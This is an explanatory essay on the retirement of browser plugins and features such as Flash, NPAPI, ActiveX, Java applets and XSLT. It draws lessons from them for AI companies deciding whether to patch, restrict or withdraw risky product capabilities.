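# Lessons from retiring browser plugins for withdrawing risky capabilities from AI products

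## What were browser plugins, and what does withdrawing a capability mean?

A browser plugin is separate software that a web browser loads to run content the browser cannot run itself. In the late 1990s and the 2000s, plugins played much of the web's video and ran most of its animations and richer games. The best known were Adobe's Flash, Microsoft's Silverlight and the Java plugin. Plugins usually ran with much of the user's own access to the computer, which also made them useful to attackers. Plugin makers spent years repairing one flaw after another, and between 2013 and 2021 the major browser makers removed support for plugins entirely. Companies selling AI products now face a similar decision when a tool, a feature or a whole model proves risky, and the plugin removals are a well-documented case of what happens when vendors withdraw something people still use.

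### Why browsers needed plugins

The first browsers showed text and, later, pictures. JavaScript, the language that lets a web page run small programs, arrived with Netscape Navigator 2.0 in the mid-1990s, but its first version could change only text elements. *Caught in the Game*, a history of browser games (Mehanna and Rudametkin, 2023), describes a version of Space Invaders made entirely of typed characters. JavaScript was too slow for proper animation, and the same script could behave differently in Netscape's browser and Microsoft's Internet Explorer.

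When a browser met an unfamiliar kind of file, it could start a "helper application", a separate program that had no contact with the page. Netscape introduced plugins in early 1996 so that such content could appear inside the page. *Plug-in Basics*, Netscape's guide for developers, recommended plugins for reusing existing code, for work that needed speed and for using operating system features that a web page could not reach.

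Developers used plugins for many things. Flash drew pictures from geometric shapes instead of grids of pixels, so animations loaded quickly even over a telephone modem. Mehanna and Rudametkin report that over 98% of browsers had Flash by 2002, and that the site Newgrounds offered more than 80,000 Flash games at its peak. YouTube launched on the Flash player in 2005. At one time Flash delivered 75% of all video on the web, according to *Flash, In Memoriam* by Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. The online game RuneScape ran on Java. In the 1990s, South Korea standardised on a plugin that people needed for secure banking and government sites, according to How-To Geek's *Remembering ActiveX Controls, the Web's Biggest Mistake*. Plugins also handled video calls, copy protection, screen capture and access to webcams and USB devices, all of which are covered in The Chromium Projects' *NPAPI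 deprecation*, a guide for developers who had to find replacements.

### What happened when a page used a plugin

When someone in the late 1990s opened a page with a short video in it, the browser matched the video to a plugin. Netscape's guide sets out the steps, and Linux Journal's *Netscape Plug-Ins* describes the same process.

1. When the browser starts, it searches a folder for plugins and records which content types each one handles. A content type (or MIME type) is a short label, such as "audio/mp3", for the sort of data in a file.
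2. The page contains a tag that names the video file and gives the size of the rectangle it should fill. From the tag, or from the ending of the file's name, the browser works out the content type. It cannot show this type itself, so it looks for a plugin that can.
3. The browser loads the plugin's code into memory, initialises it and creates a copy for this page.
4. The browser hands over the data as it arrives from the website. The plugin decodes it, draws the picture and receives the user's clicks and keystrokes. It can also fetch further data from the network.
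5. When the user leaves the page, the browser deletes the copy, and it unloads the code once no other page needs it.

The danger arose when a plugin decoded a file from whatever website the user visited. Plugins were native code, which runs directly on the machine like any installed program. In *NPAPI Plugins*, a 2009 page for developers of Chrome extensions, Google warned that plugin code had the user's full permissions and that Chrome did not shield it from malicious input in any way.

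An attacker could use this through a common kind of flaw. Say the plugin sets aside room for 100 characters and copies in whatever the file contains without checking the length. A file with 500 characters overwrites the neighbouring memory, and an attacker who chooses those characters carefully can make the plugin run the attacker's own instructions. Those instructions have the user's rights, so they can read documents or install software. The user only has to open a page, and might see no sign of the plugin, because Netscape let page authors mark a plugin as hidden so that it ran without drawing anything on the screen.

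Removing a plugin from one computer was easy, and on Unix, according to Linux Journal, the user just deleted a file. But removing it for everyone meant breaking every page that still relied on it.

### The technologies behind the name

Most browsers other than Internet Explorer loaded plugins through the Netscape Plugin Application Programming Interface (NPAPI). An application programming interface (API) is a set of functions through which one piece of software uses another. Chromium Blog's *The road to safer, more stable, and flashier Flash* (2012) describes NPAPI as "a thin layer of glue" between the browser and a native program. Because the layer was thin, plugin makers could add features without waiting for the browser makers, and the browser had little control over what a plugin did.

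ActiveX was Microsoft's counterpart, introduced in 1996 for Internet Explorer. A website could offer a component, called a control, that ran inside the browser once the user had downloaded it. Microsoft's *Designing Secure ActiveX Controls* told developers that a control could do anything the user could do from that computer. It also warned of "repurposing", in which any website that knew a control's identifier could call it. Other sites could therefore use a control that someone had installed for a bank's site, unless the control's author had restricted it to particular addresses.

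Java applets were small programs that downloaded with a web page and ran inside the Java plugin. Their designers had planned for untrusted code. *So Long and Thanks for All the Applets* (Inside Java, 2025), by Oracle's Java team, explains that an applet ran in a sandbox, which limits what a program can reach. The applet could not open local files without permission, and it could connect only to the server it came from. These limits protected the user as long as the sandbox had no flaws, and Mehanna and Rudametkin describe a long history of security problems.

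Flash began in 1996 as an animation tool. It gained a scripting language in 2000, and games started to appear then. Silverlight was Microsoft's media plugin, and many sites used it to stream video.

Google tried to keep plugins but contain them. Its successor to NPAPI, known as PPAPI or Pepper, ran plugins inside a sandbox as strong as the one Chrome used for ordinary web pages. Google and Adobe spent more than two years moving Flash to PPAPI, and the new version reached all Chrome users on Windows in August 2012. Flash crashes fell by about 20%, according to the Chromium Blog. Because Flash had moved to PPAPI, Chrome could drop NPAPI in 2015 and still run Flash.

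### Patch, restriction, deprecation and withdrawal

Take a plugin that plays video, and suppose a researcher finds that a malformed file can take over the computer.

The plugin's maker can issue a patch, which repairs that one flaw. The new version checks the length of the data and plays videos as before, but any undiscovered flaws remain.

The browser maker can restrict the plugin by limiting who may use it, when or how. The browser might run it only after a click, only on approved sites, or only in companies whose administrators ask for it. The capability stays in the product for anyone who meets the condition, including a user whom an attacker has persuaded to click.

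The browser maker can instead announce that the plugin will stop working next September. Deprecation means both this announcement and the months that follow it. The plugin still works during those months, but website owners now have a deadline.

In September the browser stops loading the plugin. This is withdrawal, and it leaves a gap where the video was. It also removes both the known flaw and the undiscovered ones, at least for people who have the new version of the browser. The plugin's dependents are the people, organisations and software that stop working as they did before.

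Google took Chrome's NPAPI support through the whole sequence. It began the deprecation with *Saying Goodbye to Our Old Friend NPAPI* (2013), and the later steps come from the schedule it published for developers.

| Date | Step in Google's schedule | What kind of step |
|---|---|---|
| September 2013 | Google announces the phase-out | Deprecation begins |
| January 2014 | Chrome blocks plugins until the user accepts them, apart from a few popular ones | Restriction |
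| Mid-2014 | The block becomes harder to get past | Tighter restriction |
| January 2015 | The popular plugins lose their exemption | Tighter restriction |
| April 2015 | Chrome switches NPAPI off; advanced users and companies can switch it back on | Withdrawal for most people, restriction for the rest |
| September 2015 | Google removes the override | Withdrawal |

The April 2015 step shows that there is no sharp line between restricting a capability and withdrawing it. Ordinary users lost the plugin, but companies whose administrators knew which setting to change could keep using it for another five months.

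Use fell well before that. Justin Schuh, the Google engineer in charge of the retirement, reported the share of Chrome users who launched each plugin in a month in *The Final Countdown for NPAPI* (Schuh, 2014). Between September 2013 and October 2014, Java fell from 8.9% to 3.7%, Silverlight from 15% to 11%, and Google Earth from 9.1% to 0.1%. Probably both the blocking and the decisions of plugin makers and site owners to switch to something else ahead of the deadline contributed, but their effects can't be separated using these figures.

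PPAPI fits these terms a little awkwardly because its sandbox, which is best counted as a restriction, limits what the plugin may do without restricting its users.

Withdrawing a technology may remove only some of the capabilities it provided. Microsoft launched its Edge browser without ActiveX, and its *A break from the past, part 2* (2015) notes that "removed APIs do not necessarily mean removed capabilities". Edge had Flash and a PDF viewer built in, and newer web standards covered much of the rest, so users could still watch a video. But websites could no longer use Edge to run native components on the user's machine, a capability that had benefited attackers as much as anyone. Microsoft kept ActiveX in Internet Explorer on Windows 10 for customers who depended on it.

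### The main removals since 2013

- September 2013: Google announces that Chrome will phase out NPAPI, and expects to finish before the end of 2014.
- Spring 2014: Chrome for Linux drops NPAPI, with release 35.
- Summer 2015: Microsoft releases Edge without ActiveX and therefore, as TechSpot reported, without Microsoft's own Silverlight.
- September 2015: Chrome drops NPAPI entirely.
- March 2017: Firefox 52 drops every NPAPI plugin except Flash; Mozilla's *Firefox Release Notes* name Silverlight, Java and Acrobat among the losses. In Mozilla's *NPAPI Plugins in Firefox* (2015) the target had been the end of 2016.
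- September 2018: Apple's Safari 12 drops every NPAPI plugin except Flash.
- September 2020: Safari 14 drops Flash.
- End of 2020: Adobe stops supporting Flash.
- January 2021: Firefox 85 drops Flash, and with it the last of NPAPI.
- June 2022: the date that Google had set, two years earlier, for removing PPAPI from Chrome.
- 17 March 2026: Oracle (2026) releases Java 26, which no longer contains the Applet API, the part of Java on which applets were built.

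### Withdrawal for risk, and retirement for cost or age

The removal of the Applet API belongs in the list, but it differs from most of the other events. *JEP 504* (2024), OpenJDK's formal proposal, gives obsolescence as the reason. Browsers no longer ran applets. The Java developers had deprecated the API in 2017, dropped their tool for testing applets in 2018, marked the API for removal in 2021 and permanently disabled the sandbox in 2025. By then the API was, in the proposal's words, "unused and unusable", and the proposal identifies no substantial risk to applications from deleting it. No new attack forced the decision. This was retirement for age, in which a feature is removed because it takes work to maintain and hardly anyone would miss it.

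Withdrawing a capability because of risk means removing something people still want because leaving it in place is dangerous. Real cases seldom fit this definition neatly. In its 2013 announcement, Google blamed NPAPI for hangs, crashes, security incidents and complicated code. Microsoft listed security among its reasons for dropping ActiveX and other old technologies, along with speed, reliability and compatibility with other browsers, and was pleased to have deleted over 220,000 lines of code. Oracle promised better security in its press release on removing the Applet API, even though the API had long been obsolete.

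A rough test is whether the vendor would have removed the feature even if it had been safe. Applets would have gone by 2026 anyway. NPAPI in 2013 is harder to judge. Six plugins were each still used by more than 5% of Chrome's users, but the crashes and tangled code might eventually have led Chrome to drop it anyway.

The distinction matters because retiring something for age can seem to cause little disruption when its dependents left long before, and then we can learn very little from it about the disruption of removing something popular. The Applet API still had a few dependents, though. Some programmers had never written an applet but used the API's AudioClip component to play sounds. Oracle's team added a replacement for it in Java 25, one release before the removal. They had been preparing for ten years, partly by rewriting their own tests, thousands of which used the API. Anyone who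 still needs applets can run them on Java 8, where Oracle continues to support them.

### Why AI products raise the same choice

An AI product is also made of parts that its maker can change separately. These include the model, features such as voice or image generation, and tools that let the model search the web, open files or run programs, sometimes on material from strangers and with the user's own access. Any of these can turn out to be dangerous after people have come to rely on it. The company can then fix the specific failure and keep the feature running, limit the feature to certain customers or uses, or switch it off for everyone, with or without warning. A fix may leave other flaws undiscovered, while switching the feature off takes it away from users who did nothing wrong and had built their work or habits around it. Browser makers had to weigh the same two drawbacks in 2013.

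## When is removing a feature better than patching it?

Whether to patch a feature or remove it depends mostly on the flaws that nobody has found yet, and on what people would lose if the feature went. Removal is the better choice when:

expected harm from undiscovered flaws + cost of upkeep > value lost to dependents

The expected harm is roughly the number of flaws that attackers will find and exploit before the vendor fixes them, multiplied by the damage each one does. That damage depends on how many people have the feature in their browser and hardly at all on how many use it, because an attacker's page can call up a feature its victim has never heard of. Upkeep is the work of maintaining, testing and repairing the code. The value lost is the number of dependents multiplied by what each one loses after moving to the best replacement, including the work of moving. This loss is small for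 a site owner who can restore a page by adding one line, but large for a company whose ordering system stops working.

Nobody can measure these quantities directly, especially undiscovered flaws. Vendors instead rely on past flaws, the amount of code, and usage telemetry, which automatically counts how often people use a feature. Much of the argument over removals is about whether these are good proxies.

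### When the flaws keep coming

The trend in flaws over several years is a better guide to whether to remove a feature than any single flaw, since all large programs have flaws. If researchers find 20 flaws in a component in one year, then 10, then 5, then 2, they seem to be running out of flaws to find, and patching is working. If they find 10 every year for five years, the best guess for next year is another 10, and the repairs have not made the component noticeably safer. Flash kept needing repairs like this for years.

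Repairs can also add flaws. Snyder, Taylor and Kanich (2017), in *Most Websites Don't Need to Vibrate*, cite earlier research suggesting that fixes often introduce nearly as many bugs as they remove. They treat a history of flaws as a warning both for this reason and because it suggests that the code's task is hard to program safely, whoever writes the next version.

A steady count of flaws can mislead, though, because it partly reflects how hard people are looking. Google's *Stable Channel Update for Desktop* (2026) lists 204 security fixes in a single release of Chrome, and credits two of the six critical ones to an Anthropic researcher working with the company's AI model Claude. Searching on this scale will turn up flaws in almost any old code, including code worth keeping. The choice between removing and patching then depends on whether anyone is available to repair the flaws. Old components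 with few users tend to have few maintainers, so known flaws may accumulate in them.

Microsoft's Equation Editor, a small program for writing formulas in Office documents, was an extreme case. Microsoft had included a newer replacement since Office 2007. In November 2017 the security company Embedi described a flaw in the old editor, whose program file dated from 2000. A malicious document could overwrite the editor's memory and run the attacker's code. After Microsoft issued a patch, researchers at 0patch, a company that makes unofficial security fixes, compared the old and new files and concluded that someone had edited the machine code by hand. This suggested that Microsoft could no longer easily rebuild the program from its source code. Researchers soon reported more flaws, and Microsoft deleted the editor from Office in its January 2018 security update.

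There was no long notice period. Attackers were already using the flaws, so each month of notice would have been another month of attacks. Users also lost fairly little, since old formulas still appeared in documents and could be edited in another program. Both the risk and the small loss favored removal, which is not true of most disputed features.

### What websites would miss

Browser makers have many features they could consider removing. In *Browser Feature Usage on the Modern Web*, Snyder, Ansari and colleagues (2016) sent an automated browser to the 10,000 most popular websites, where it clicked, scrolled and typed at random. Over half of the 1,392 features that Firefox offered to scripts went unused. Even this count overstates how many features people need. A blog, for example, might use a drawing feature only to identify its visitors secretly, and they would notice nothing if it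 stopped working.

Snyder, Taylor and Kanich therefore removed features in their 2017 study and observed what broke. They sorted the same 1,392 features of Firefox 43 into 74 web standards, each defining a group of related functions such as 3D graphics or sound. Deleting a feature outright would have crashed any script that called it, including parts unrelated to the feature, so they substituted a dummy object that accepted any instruction and did nothing.

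For each standard, the researchers randomly picked 40 of the popular sites that used it, or took all of them if there were fewer than 40. Two undergraduates then visited each site. They spent a minute in an ordinary browser doing as much as they could, such as reading articles, playing videos or putting goods in a shopping basket, and then another minute trying to do the same things with the standard disabled. They scored the site 1 if they saw no difference, 2 if something had changed but they could still finish their tasks, and 3 if they could not. Only a 3 counted as broken. The students worked separately and gave the same score about 97% of the time. The tests covered 1,684 combinations of a site and a disabled standard and took more than 500 hours.

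Over 60% of the standards could each be removed on their own with no noticeable effect. But disabling DOM 1, which lets scripts change a page's text and appearance, broke an estimated 69% of sites (the paper's own table has 63%). Even more sites needed DOM 2 Core, which extends those functions.

The researchers then read through 1,554 public records of security flaws that mentioned Firefox, going back to 2010. They traced 175 of the flaws to 39 of the standards, and found none for the other 35. The flaws were very unevenly spread:

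| Standard | What it is for | Sites broken without it | Past flaws | High or severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DOM 2 Core | Changing the page | 89% | 0 | 0 |
| XMLHttpRequest | Fetching data without reloading the page | 32% | 11 | 4 |
| WebGL | 3D graphics | Under 1% | 31 | 22 |
| Web Workers | Running scripts in the background | 0% | 16 | 9 |
| WebRTC | Video calls and direct connections | 0% | 15 | 4 |
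| Canvas | Drawing | 0% | 14 | 6 |
| SVG | Changing vector images by script | 0% | 13 | 10 |
| Web Audio | Producing and processing sound | 0% | 10 | 5 |

Some flaws affected two standards, so there were 188 links between a flaw and a standard. The standards in the last six rows, which the testers hardly ever needed, account for 99 of those links, or more than half.

Selective removal seems to improve security while breaking few sites. When Snyder and colleagues blocked 15 standards together, they cut off the code behind 52% of past flaws, and broke 7% of the most popular sites and 4% of a sample of less popular ones. Blocking 45 standards raised the share of flaws to 72% but broke 16% and 12% of sites, so the additional 30 standards gave much less protection for each site broken.

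The "0%" entries are weak evidence that a feature is unnecessary, however, because the testers were not logged in and spent only a minute on each site. A video call usually needs an account and another person, so this method would seldom have shown that WebRTC was necessary. In the automated survey, only 24 of the 10,000 sites used it. Removing WebRTC on that evidence would have taken away the basis for video meetings in the browser, which became common a few years later. The researchers also named Canvas and Web Audio as candidates for removal, and browsers still include both.

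The researchers knew about this problem. With 45 standards blocked, they had to restore three before YouTube's search, playback and full-screen mode worked, and one for Google Maps. They therefore mainly proposed restricting risky features, by blocking them on unfamiliar sites and allowing them on trusted ones. They called removing everything inessential impractical. The study is good evidence that an unknown website rarely needs most of what a browser offers. It is weaker evidence for removing a given feature from everyone, because the people who need the feature may be doing things the testers could not.

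### How rare is rare enough?

*Blink principles of web compatibility* (Byers, 2017) describes how the developers of Blink, the part of Chrome that displays web pages, decide on changes that will break existing pages. Three of a small group of senior engineers must approve each change. Between April 2013 and March 2017, the group considered over 200 proposals and approved some version of about 85% of them.

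Byers starts from the share of page views that removing a feature would affect. One in 1,000 is large. One in 100,000, or 0.001%, is small but not trivial, and engineers often treat it as the limit for removal. Below about one in 10 million, the effect is generally trivial. These thresholds are low because Chrome users view about 771 billion pages a month, so seriously breaking even one page view in a million would frustrate somebody about every three seconds.

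How widely a feature is used is only a starting point for deciding whether to remove it. The kind of breakage also matters, since a missing border is less serious than a page that will not scroll. When the affected sites are popular, Google can often contact a few companies and ask them to change their code, whereas thousands of small sites may have nobody to contact. Byers counts a removal as high risk if nothing else can do the same job, however minor the job. He will also accept more breakage when the change makes users safer. For example, Chrome stopped web pages from sending the whole browser window to a "data URL", an address that contains the page itself, because criminals used this to imitate other sites. It did so even though about 0.05% of page navigations relied on the feature, 50 times the usual limit.

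### XSLT, at 50 times the usual limit

The same figure came up again when a Google engineer proposed removing XSLT from Chrome, in *Intent to Deprecate and Remove* (Freed, 2025). XSLT is a language for turning XML, a text format for structured data, into something readable such as a web page. A site might use it to show a news feed as a list instead of raw code. Browsers have only ever adopted the first version, from 1999.

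Pages can use XSLT in two ways. An XML file can name a stylesheet in a line at the top, which happened on about 0.001% of page loads. Or a script can use a function called XSLTProcessor, which happened on about 0.05%. That is about 50 times the 0.001% level at which a removal normally starts to look safe, and in Chrome it amounts to more than 380 million page views a month.

The security case for removing XSLT rested on libxslt, the library that processed it in Chrome. The library is old, complex and written in C, a language prone to the same memory-overwriting flaws that attackers used in plugins. Attackers could reach it from any web page. Nobody maintained it for about six months of 2025, and Freed wrote that it was behind several recent high-profile exploits. Every Chrome user carried this risk, even though only one page load in 2,000 used XSLTProcessor.

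Sites can also use a feature without needing it. Freed estimated that about 75% of the sites that triggered the counter would show no visible damage without XSLT, in some cases because they already had a JavaScript substitute. Google also offered a polyfill, a script that site owners can add to a page to replace a missing browser feature. It restored 82% of the sites that did break, usually with a single added line. The table below estimates the numbers per billion page loads. It makes the large assumption that page loads follow the same proportions as sites, and its second column uses the lower figure of 0.02% from Google's public explanation, *Removing XSLT for a more secure browser*.

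| Page loads per billion | If 0.05% use XSLT | If 0.02% use XSLT |
|---|---|---|
| Use XSLT | 500,000 | 200,000 |
| Visibly break without it | 125,000 | 50,000 |
| Still break with the polyfill added | 22,500 | 9,000 |

So the lasting damage might be close to the usual limit of 10,000, but only if every site owner who could add the polyfill did so. If none did, it would be several times the limit. The proposal has detailed figures for the loss but none for the harm avoided. It does not estimate how many flaws remained in libxslt or how many people attackers had reached through it. The case for removal rested on a judgement that the risk was plainly large enough to justify it, which is probably right for neglected C code open to the whole web.

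Google could have rewritten the library in a safer language instead. One developer asked whether a version in Rust, which prevents most memory errors, might bring XSLT back, and Freed replied that this was not the current plan. Google did plan a Rust rewrite of the code that reads XML. Far more depends on reading XML than on XSLT, so removing it would have done enough harm to justify the rewrite.

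#### The timetable

- 28 October 2025: Chrome starts to show early warnings to developers.
- 2 December 2025: the official deprecation begins.
- During 2026: Google switches XSLT off in test versions of Chrome. The first plan had this starting in March, but the engineers who approved it asked for an earlier start, to find breakage sooner.
- 25 August 2026: the exemptions open for testing. Individual sites can register to keep XSLT for a time, and companies can keep it on the computers they manage.
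- 17 November 2026: XSLT stops working for everyone else.
- 17 August 2027: the exemptions end.

The removal shipped on the planned date, 17 November, but in Chrome 158 instead of Chrome 155, the version named in the proposal. Newswire's *Chrome 158 drops XSLT, New Zealand sitemaps show raw code* (2026), which the site labels as written by AI, cites Chromium's source code and reports that XSLT was on by default in version 157 and off in 158. Taylor (2026), in *Your WordPress Sitemap Isn't Broken*, also reported the removal that week. The exemptions are now due to end in version 176 instead of 164, with the date unchanged. Microsoft plans to switch XSLT off in Edge 159 in December 2026, according to Windows Forum's *Microsoft Edge Retires Native XSLT* (2026).

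Early damage seems to have been mild. Newswire checked the sitemaps of 50 well-known New Zealand websites. A sitemap is a file that lists a site's pages for search engines, and many sites had used XSLT to make theirs readable to people. Of the 36 sitemaps Newswire could read, nine now opened in Chrome as raw code. Search engines were unaffected because they never needed the styling. The check covered only one harmless use, so we can conclude little from it about applications that needed XSLT to work.

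Even with a year's notice, some suppliers missed the deadline. Yoast, which makes a popular add-on for the publishing software WordPress, removed the stylesheet from its sitemaps the day after Chrome 158 came out. WordPress scheduled its own change for 8 December, three weeks late.

#### What users objected to

Freed himself reported that developers' comments were negative on the whole. In *Removing XSLT from the browser*, Tovey-Walsh (2025) expected the change to break thousands of pages belonging to Saxonica, which makes XSLT software, and perhaps tens of thousands of others. He also saw it as a step towards a web with only one kind of browser.

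In the discussion under the proposal, the owner of a simple website asked how to make a news feed presentable without XSLT. One of Chrome's senior engineers suggested the polyfill. The owner asked why Chrome couldn't apply it automatically if the fix was that easy, and the engineer answered that building it in and maintaining it would be much harder than it seemed. That may well be true, but removal also shifts work from Google, which stops maintaining one library, to thousands of site owners, who each get a small job.

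Nobody will do that job for an abandoned page. A commenter on *No, Google Did Not Unilaterally Decide to Kill XSLT* (Meyer, 2025) pointed out that pages made 20 years ago are unlikely to produce bug reports when they break. Their readers can install a browser extension that restores XSLT, if they realise what has gone wrong. Byers accepts that much of the web is unmaintained, and he holds that the vast majority of sites should keep working forever. Removing XSLT was an exception to that principle, and part of the burden fell on people who wanted to read those old pages.

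### Does telemetry miss the uses that matter?

Removing a feature can cause serious problems even when it is rarely used. Byers describes an example from Chrome, the removal of "filesystem" addresses, a way of opening locally stored files, from embedded pages. Chrome's counter put their use at 0.0000008% of page views, or about 6,000 a month across all of Chrome, far below the level he calls trivial. Some customers' systems still broke so badly that Google had to arrange emergency relief.

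A function called showModalDialog, which opened a window and made the page wait for an answer, was used in less than 0.006% of page views, but nothing else did quite the same thing. Removing it caused a great deal of trouble, particularly inside companies. Google had not expected this because it knew so little about how companies used the function.

Google's usage data has predictable gaps. Some companies switch off reporting to Google, and their internal pages don't appear in public surveys of the web. China blocks Google's measurement servers, and other browsers built on Chromium send Google no data. Page-view counts also understate the use of games and other applications that people keep open for hours, because each session may register as one view. A hospital system that staff open once each morning, for example, would look almost unused.

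Usage counts can also be too high. Chrome's developers once wanted to remove some old constants from the object that describes clicks and keystrokes. In an interview with the software company Igalia, Byers recalled that the counter showed use all over the web. The cause was generic code that copied every property of the object, regardless of what it was. Google deleted the constants and heard no complaints.

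Test versions are of limited help because the people who install them are not typical users, and companies rarely install them. Chrome's developers have come to rely more on correcting mistakes quickly. Byers argued that a good feedback loop matters more than perfect prediction. The developers give each new version to about 1% of ordinary users a week early and watch for problems. They also put risky changes behind a remote switch, so they can restore a feature without issuing a new version. They learned the value of the switch when a new feature clashed with a popular business application and they had to rush out a replacement release.

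This is a reasonable answer for a feature that the vendor can switch back on within a day. It depends on affected people noticing the problem, working out the cause and reporting it, which is easier for a company with an IT department than for someone reading an abandoned page. A low count therefore justifies investigating a removal, but not going ahead without asking who the remaining users are. The XSLT plan went beyond this minimum. Freed's team looked at about 220 sites individually, and companies got their own exemption.

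### Is security a cover for the vendor's own interests?

The vendor weighs maintaining a feature against removing it, but bears only part of the burden of either choice. Google pays to maintain a library, but much of the burden of removing it falls on site owners. How well a feature is maintained also depends partly on how much the vendor chooses to spend. Critics of the XSLT plan asked how a company as rich as Google could lack the money to maintain one library. Meyer replied that the Chrome team controls only a tiny fraction of Google's money and has to choose how to use it. His reply explains the team's decision, but he deliberately set aside the question of whether Google should have funded the work.

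Still, there is little sign that security was a pretext. By Meyer's account, someone at Mozilla raised the idea of removal before Google made it public, and the developers of Safari's engine tentatively supported it too. Google had no obvious business to gain from the end of XSLT. Removal saved all the browser makers some work, which was one of their stated reasons for it.

Manifest V3, Chrome's current set of rules for extensions (small programs that users add to a browser), is a harder case. Under the old rules, an ad blocker could inspect each of a page's requests and use its own code to decide whether to block it. Now the ad blocker gives Chrome a list of blocking rules in advance, and Chrome does the blocking. Google argued that this was safer, more private and faster because an extension no longer needed to see all of a user's traffic to block part of it. During 2024 and 2025, Chrome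 switched off extensions that relied on the old rules for ordinary users, including the full version of uBlock Origin, a popular ad blocker.

Google earns most of its revenue from advertising, so critics suspected that weaker ad blocking was the real aim. The security argument was also flawed, because malicious extensions could still be used to spy on people's browsing. Under the new rules, extensions with the right permissions could still observe requests and had lost only the power to stop them on the spot. Extensions that companies installed on their own computers kept that power, so ordinary users again bore the loss.

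If the aim was to weaken ad blockers, early measurements suggest it failed. *Privacy vs. Profit* (Lukic and Papadopoulos, 2025) compared the old and new versions of four widely used ad blockers on samples of websites with ads. It found no statistically significant drop in ad or tracker blocking, and in some cases the new versions blocked slightly more trackers.

That undercuts the prediction that ad blocking would collapse, but it can't show what Google intended. An unchanged average is also weak evidence about how users who wrote elaborate rules fared, or how quickly blockers will be able to respond when advertisers change their methods. More tellingly, Google's competitor Mozilla supports the new rule lists in Firefox but kept the old blocking method alongside them. The browser makers had agreed that XSLT was not worth its risks, but Mozilla looked at much the same danger in extensions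 and decided that users should keep the capability.

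## How was Flash removed from the web?

Flash was the hardest plugin to remove because so many people still came across it every day. In 2014, over 80% of desktop Chrome's daily users visited a site with Flash each day, according to *So long, and thanks for all the Flash* (LaForge, 2017), a post by the manager of Chrome's Flash programme. By July 2017 the figure had fallen to 17%, and in January 2021 Chrome and Firefox stopped running Flash. Google removed Flash from Chrome through a long series of small restrictions, several of which it had already tried on less popular plugins.

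### A rehearsal on less popular plugins

Google removed NPAPI from Chrome between 2013 and 2015. It blocked plugins by default, temporarily exempted the most popular ones, gave companies an override and finally deleted the code. From the day it announced the removal, Google also stopped accepting new NPAPI-based apps and extensions into the Chrome Web Store, which kept their number from growing. Developers could still update the ones already there.

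Some plugins lost users much faster than others before Chrome switched NPAPI off. The table gives the share of Chrome users who launched each one in a month, as Schuh reported it, and works out how far each share fell:

| Plugin | September 2013 | May 2014 | October 2014 | Fall over the whole period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Earth | 9.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% | about 99% |
| Unity | 9.1% | 3.1% | 1.9% | about 79% |
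| Java | 8.9% | 7.2% | 3.7% | about 58% |
| Facebook Video | 6% | 4.2% | 3% | about 50% |
| Silverlight | 15% | 13.3% | 11% | about 27% |
| Google Talk | 8.7% | 8.7% | 7% | about 20% |

Chrome had blocked Java for security reasons since before the programme began, but it exempted the other five plugins until January 2015. So the block can't explain why Unity, a system for 3D games, lost two thirds of its users in eight months. Plugin makers and site owners were probably leaving ahead of the deadline, though some might have left anyway. Java's steepest fall came after May 2014. Google made the block harder to get past that July, so the added difficulty may have mattered more for Java.

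Google had hoped to remove NPAPI support from Chrome by the end of 2014, but it let the exact timing depend on usage and feedback. With Silverlight still in wide use, it finished nine months late. Google also postponed its planned September 2014 removal of the Web Store's remaining NPAPI extensions until April 2015. A deadline that depends on usage gives more time to people who need it, but it also rewards anyone who waits to see whether the vendor will enforce it.

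Flash kept running in Chrome throughout because it no longer used NPAPI. Google had begun building Flash into the browser in 2010, when it complained in the Chromium Blog post *Bringing improved support for Adobe Flash Player to Google Chrome* (2010) that the old plugin interface was loosely specified and varied between browsers. This gave Google control over how Flash was updated and when it ran, which it later used to phase Flash out.

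### The leak of July 2015

In July 2015 someone published the internal files of Hacking Team, an Italian company that sold surveillance software to governments. Within a week the files had exposed three unpatched Flash flaws, and Mozilla responded by blocking Flash by default in Firefox, as the web developer Brown (2020) recounts. Alex Stamos, then Facebook's head of security, called on Adobe to end Flash. The Christian Science Monitor's *Flash back, Flash forward* noted that this demand was old and that journalists had been declaring Flash dead since at least 2010.

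Adobe didn't set a date for another two years. Far more software and content depended on Flash than on the Equation Editor, which Microsoft could delete within two months.

The leak doesn't seem to have determined Google's timing either. In May 2016, *Intent to implement* (LaForge, 2016) proposed that Chrome favour HTML5, the version of the web's page language that can play video and draw graphics without a plugin. LaForge's reasons were faster loading, lower power consumption and the maturity of HTML5. Later in the discussion, he mentioned security as one benefit of limiting Flash to the sites that really needed it. Asked why Google was acting now, he said that many sites had built HTML5 versions for phones and that Google's tests had found most ordinary browsing largely unchanged with Flash turned off.

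### Building the replacements

Flash did many separate jobs, and each one needed its own replacement.

| What sites used Flash for | What replaced it |
|---|---|
| Playing video | HTML5 video |
| Playing copy-protected video | Encrypted video in the browser |
| 3D graphics | WebGL |
| Running large games at speed | WebAssembly, which runs compiled programs inside a web page |
| Video calls, cameras and microphones | WebRTC |
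| Checking whether an advert was on screen | Intersection Observer |

Intersection Observer, a browser feature that detects whether part of a page is visible, shows how Google ordered the steps. Advertisers used to place Flash objects no larger than five by five pixels on a page to check whether an advert could be seen. Chrome had to start a Flash process for this, which slowed the page down. In September 2015 Chrome began to pause small Flash content from other sites, such as moving adverts, but let these tiny objects run. Slashdot reported in August 2016 that Google estimated more than 90% of Flash on the web loaded behind the scenes.

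One developer warned LaForge that the web wouldn't be ready to lose tiny Flash objects until browsers had Intersection Observer, which lets a page detect which of its parts are visible. Google added it in Chrome 51 and began blocking the objects that September, as Chromium's *Flash Roadmap* records. Chrome still let sites run tiny objects from their own servers, because smaller sites used them for jobs such as copying text to the clipboard. That exception was due to end in August 2017.

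Google sometimes did the migration itself. Many old pages still used YouTube's Flash player because their owners had never switched to the HTML5 one. From October 2016, Chrome automatically replaced the Flash player with the HTML5 player, so these pages kept working even if nobody maintained them. XSLT users asked for similar help in 2025, when Google left site owners to add the polyfill themselves. YouTube was an easier case because Google owned the site and both players did the same thing.

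In the summer of 2016, Google withdrew Swiffy, its free tool for converting Flash files into HTML5, with two weeks' notice. A maker of educational software wrote to LaForge that many firms like his had used Swiffy to convert their lessons and had missed the deadline. He asked Google to bring it back because it encouraged the move away from Flash that Google wanted.

Games were the largest gap in the web platform's replacements for Flash. A developer at a company built on Flash games told LaForge that even a small promotional game in HTML5 had taken much longer than expected and needed separate fixes for particular browsers and versions. The developer said that rewriting the company's whole catalogue would stop all other development for at least a year. Others pointed out that Candy Crush, with over 50 million monthly players on Facebook, still used Flash. LaForge conceded that the web platform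 could not yet fully replace Flash for games.

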